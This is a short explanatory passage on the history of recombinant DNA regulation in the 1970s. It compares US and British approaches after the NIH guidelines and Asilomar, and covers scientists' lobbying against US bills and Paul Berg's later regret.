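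The dates suggest that the guidelines were not enough to stop the bills. The NIH issued them in June 1976, and support for a law was strongest the following spring. Then, in the summer of 1977, scientists at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become dangerous, and biologists began to lobby hard against the bills. Some of their universities still wanted a federal law. The city of Cambridge had imposed its own rules on laboratories, and Harvard lobbied for federal standards that would override local ones, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*.

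British scientists attended Asilomar and had the same evidence about the risks as their American colleagues. In 1978 Britain legally required laboratories to notify the authorities of recombinant DNA research. Ministers could do this under an existing workplace safety law, whereas American supporters of regulation needed Congress to pass a new law. This legal difference may have affected the outcome in each country more than anything the scientists did.

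The scientists may even have made a law more likely. Few legislators had heard of the technique before Berg and his colleagues warned about it, and without that warning there might have been no bills to defeat. Berg came to regret the political fight that followed, calling it "nightmarish and disastrous" in a letter, quoted by Distillations, to a senator.
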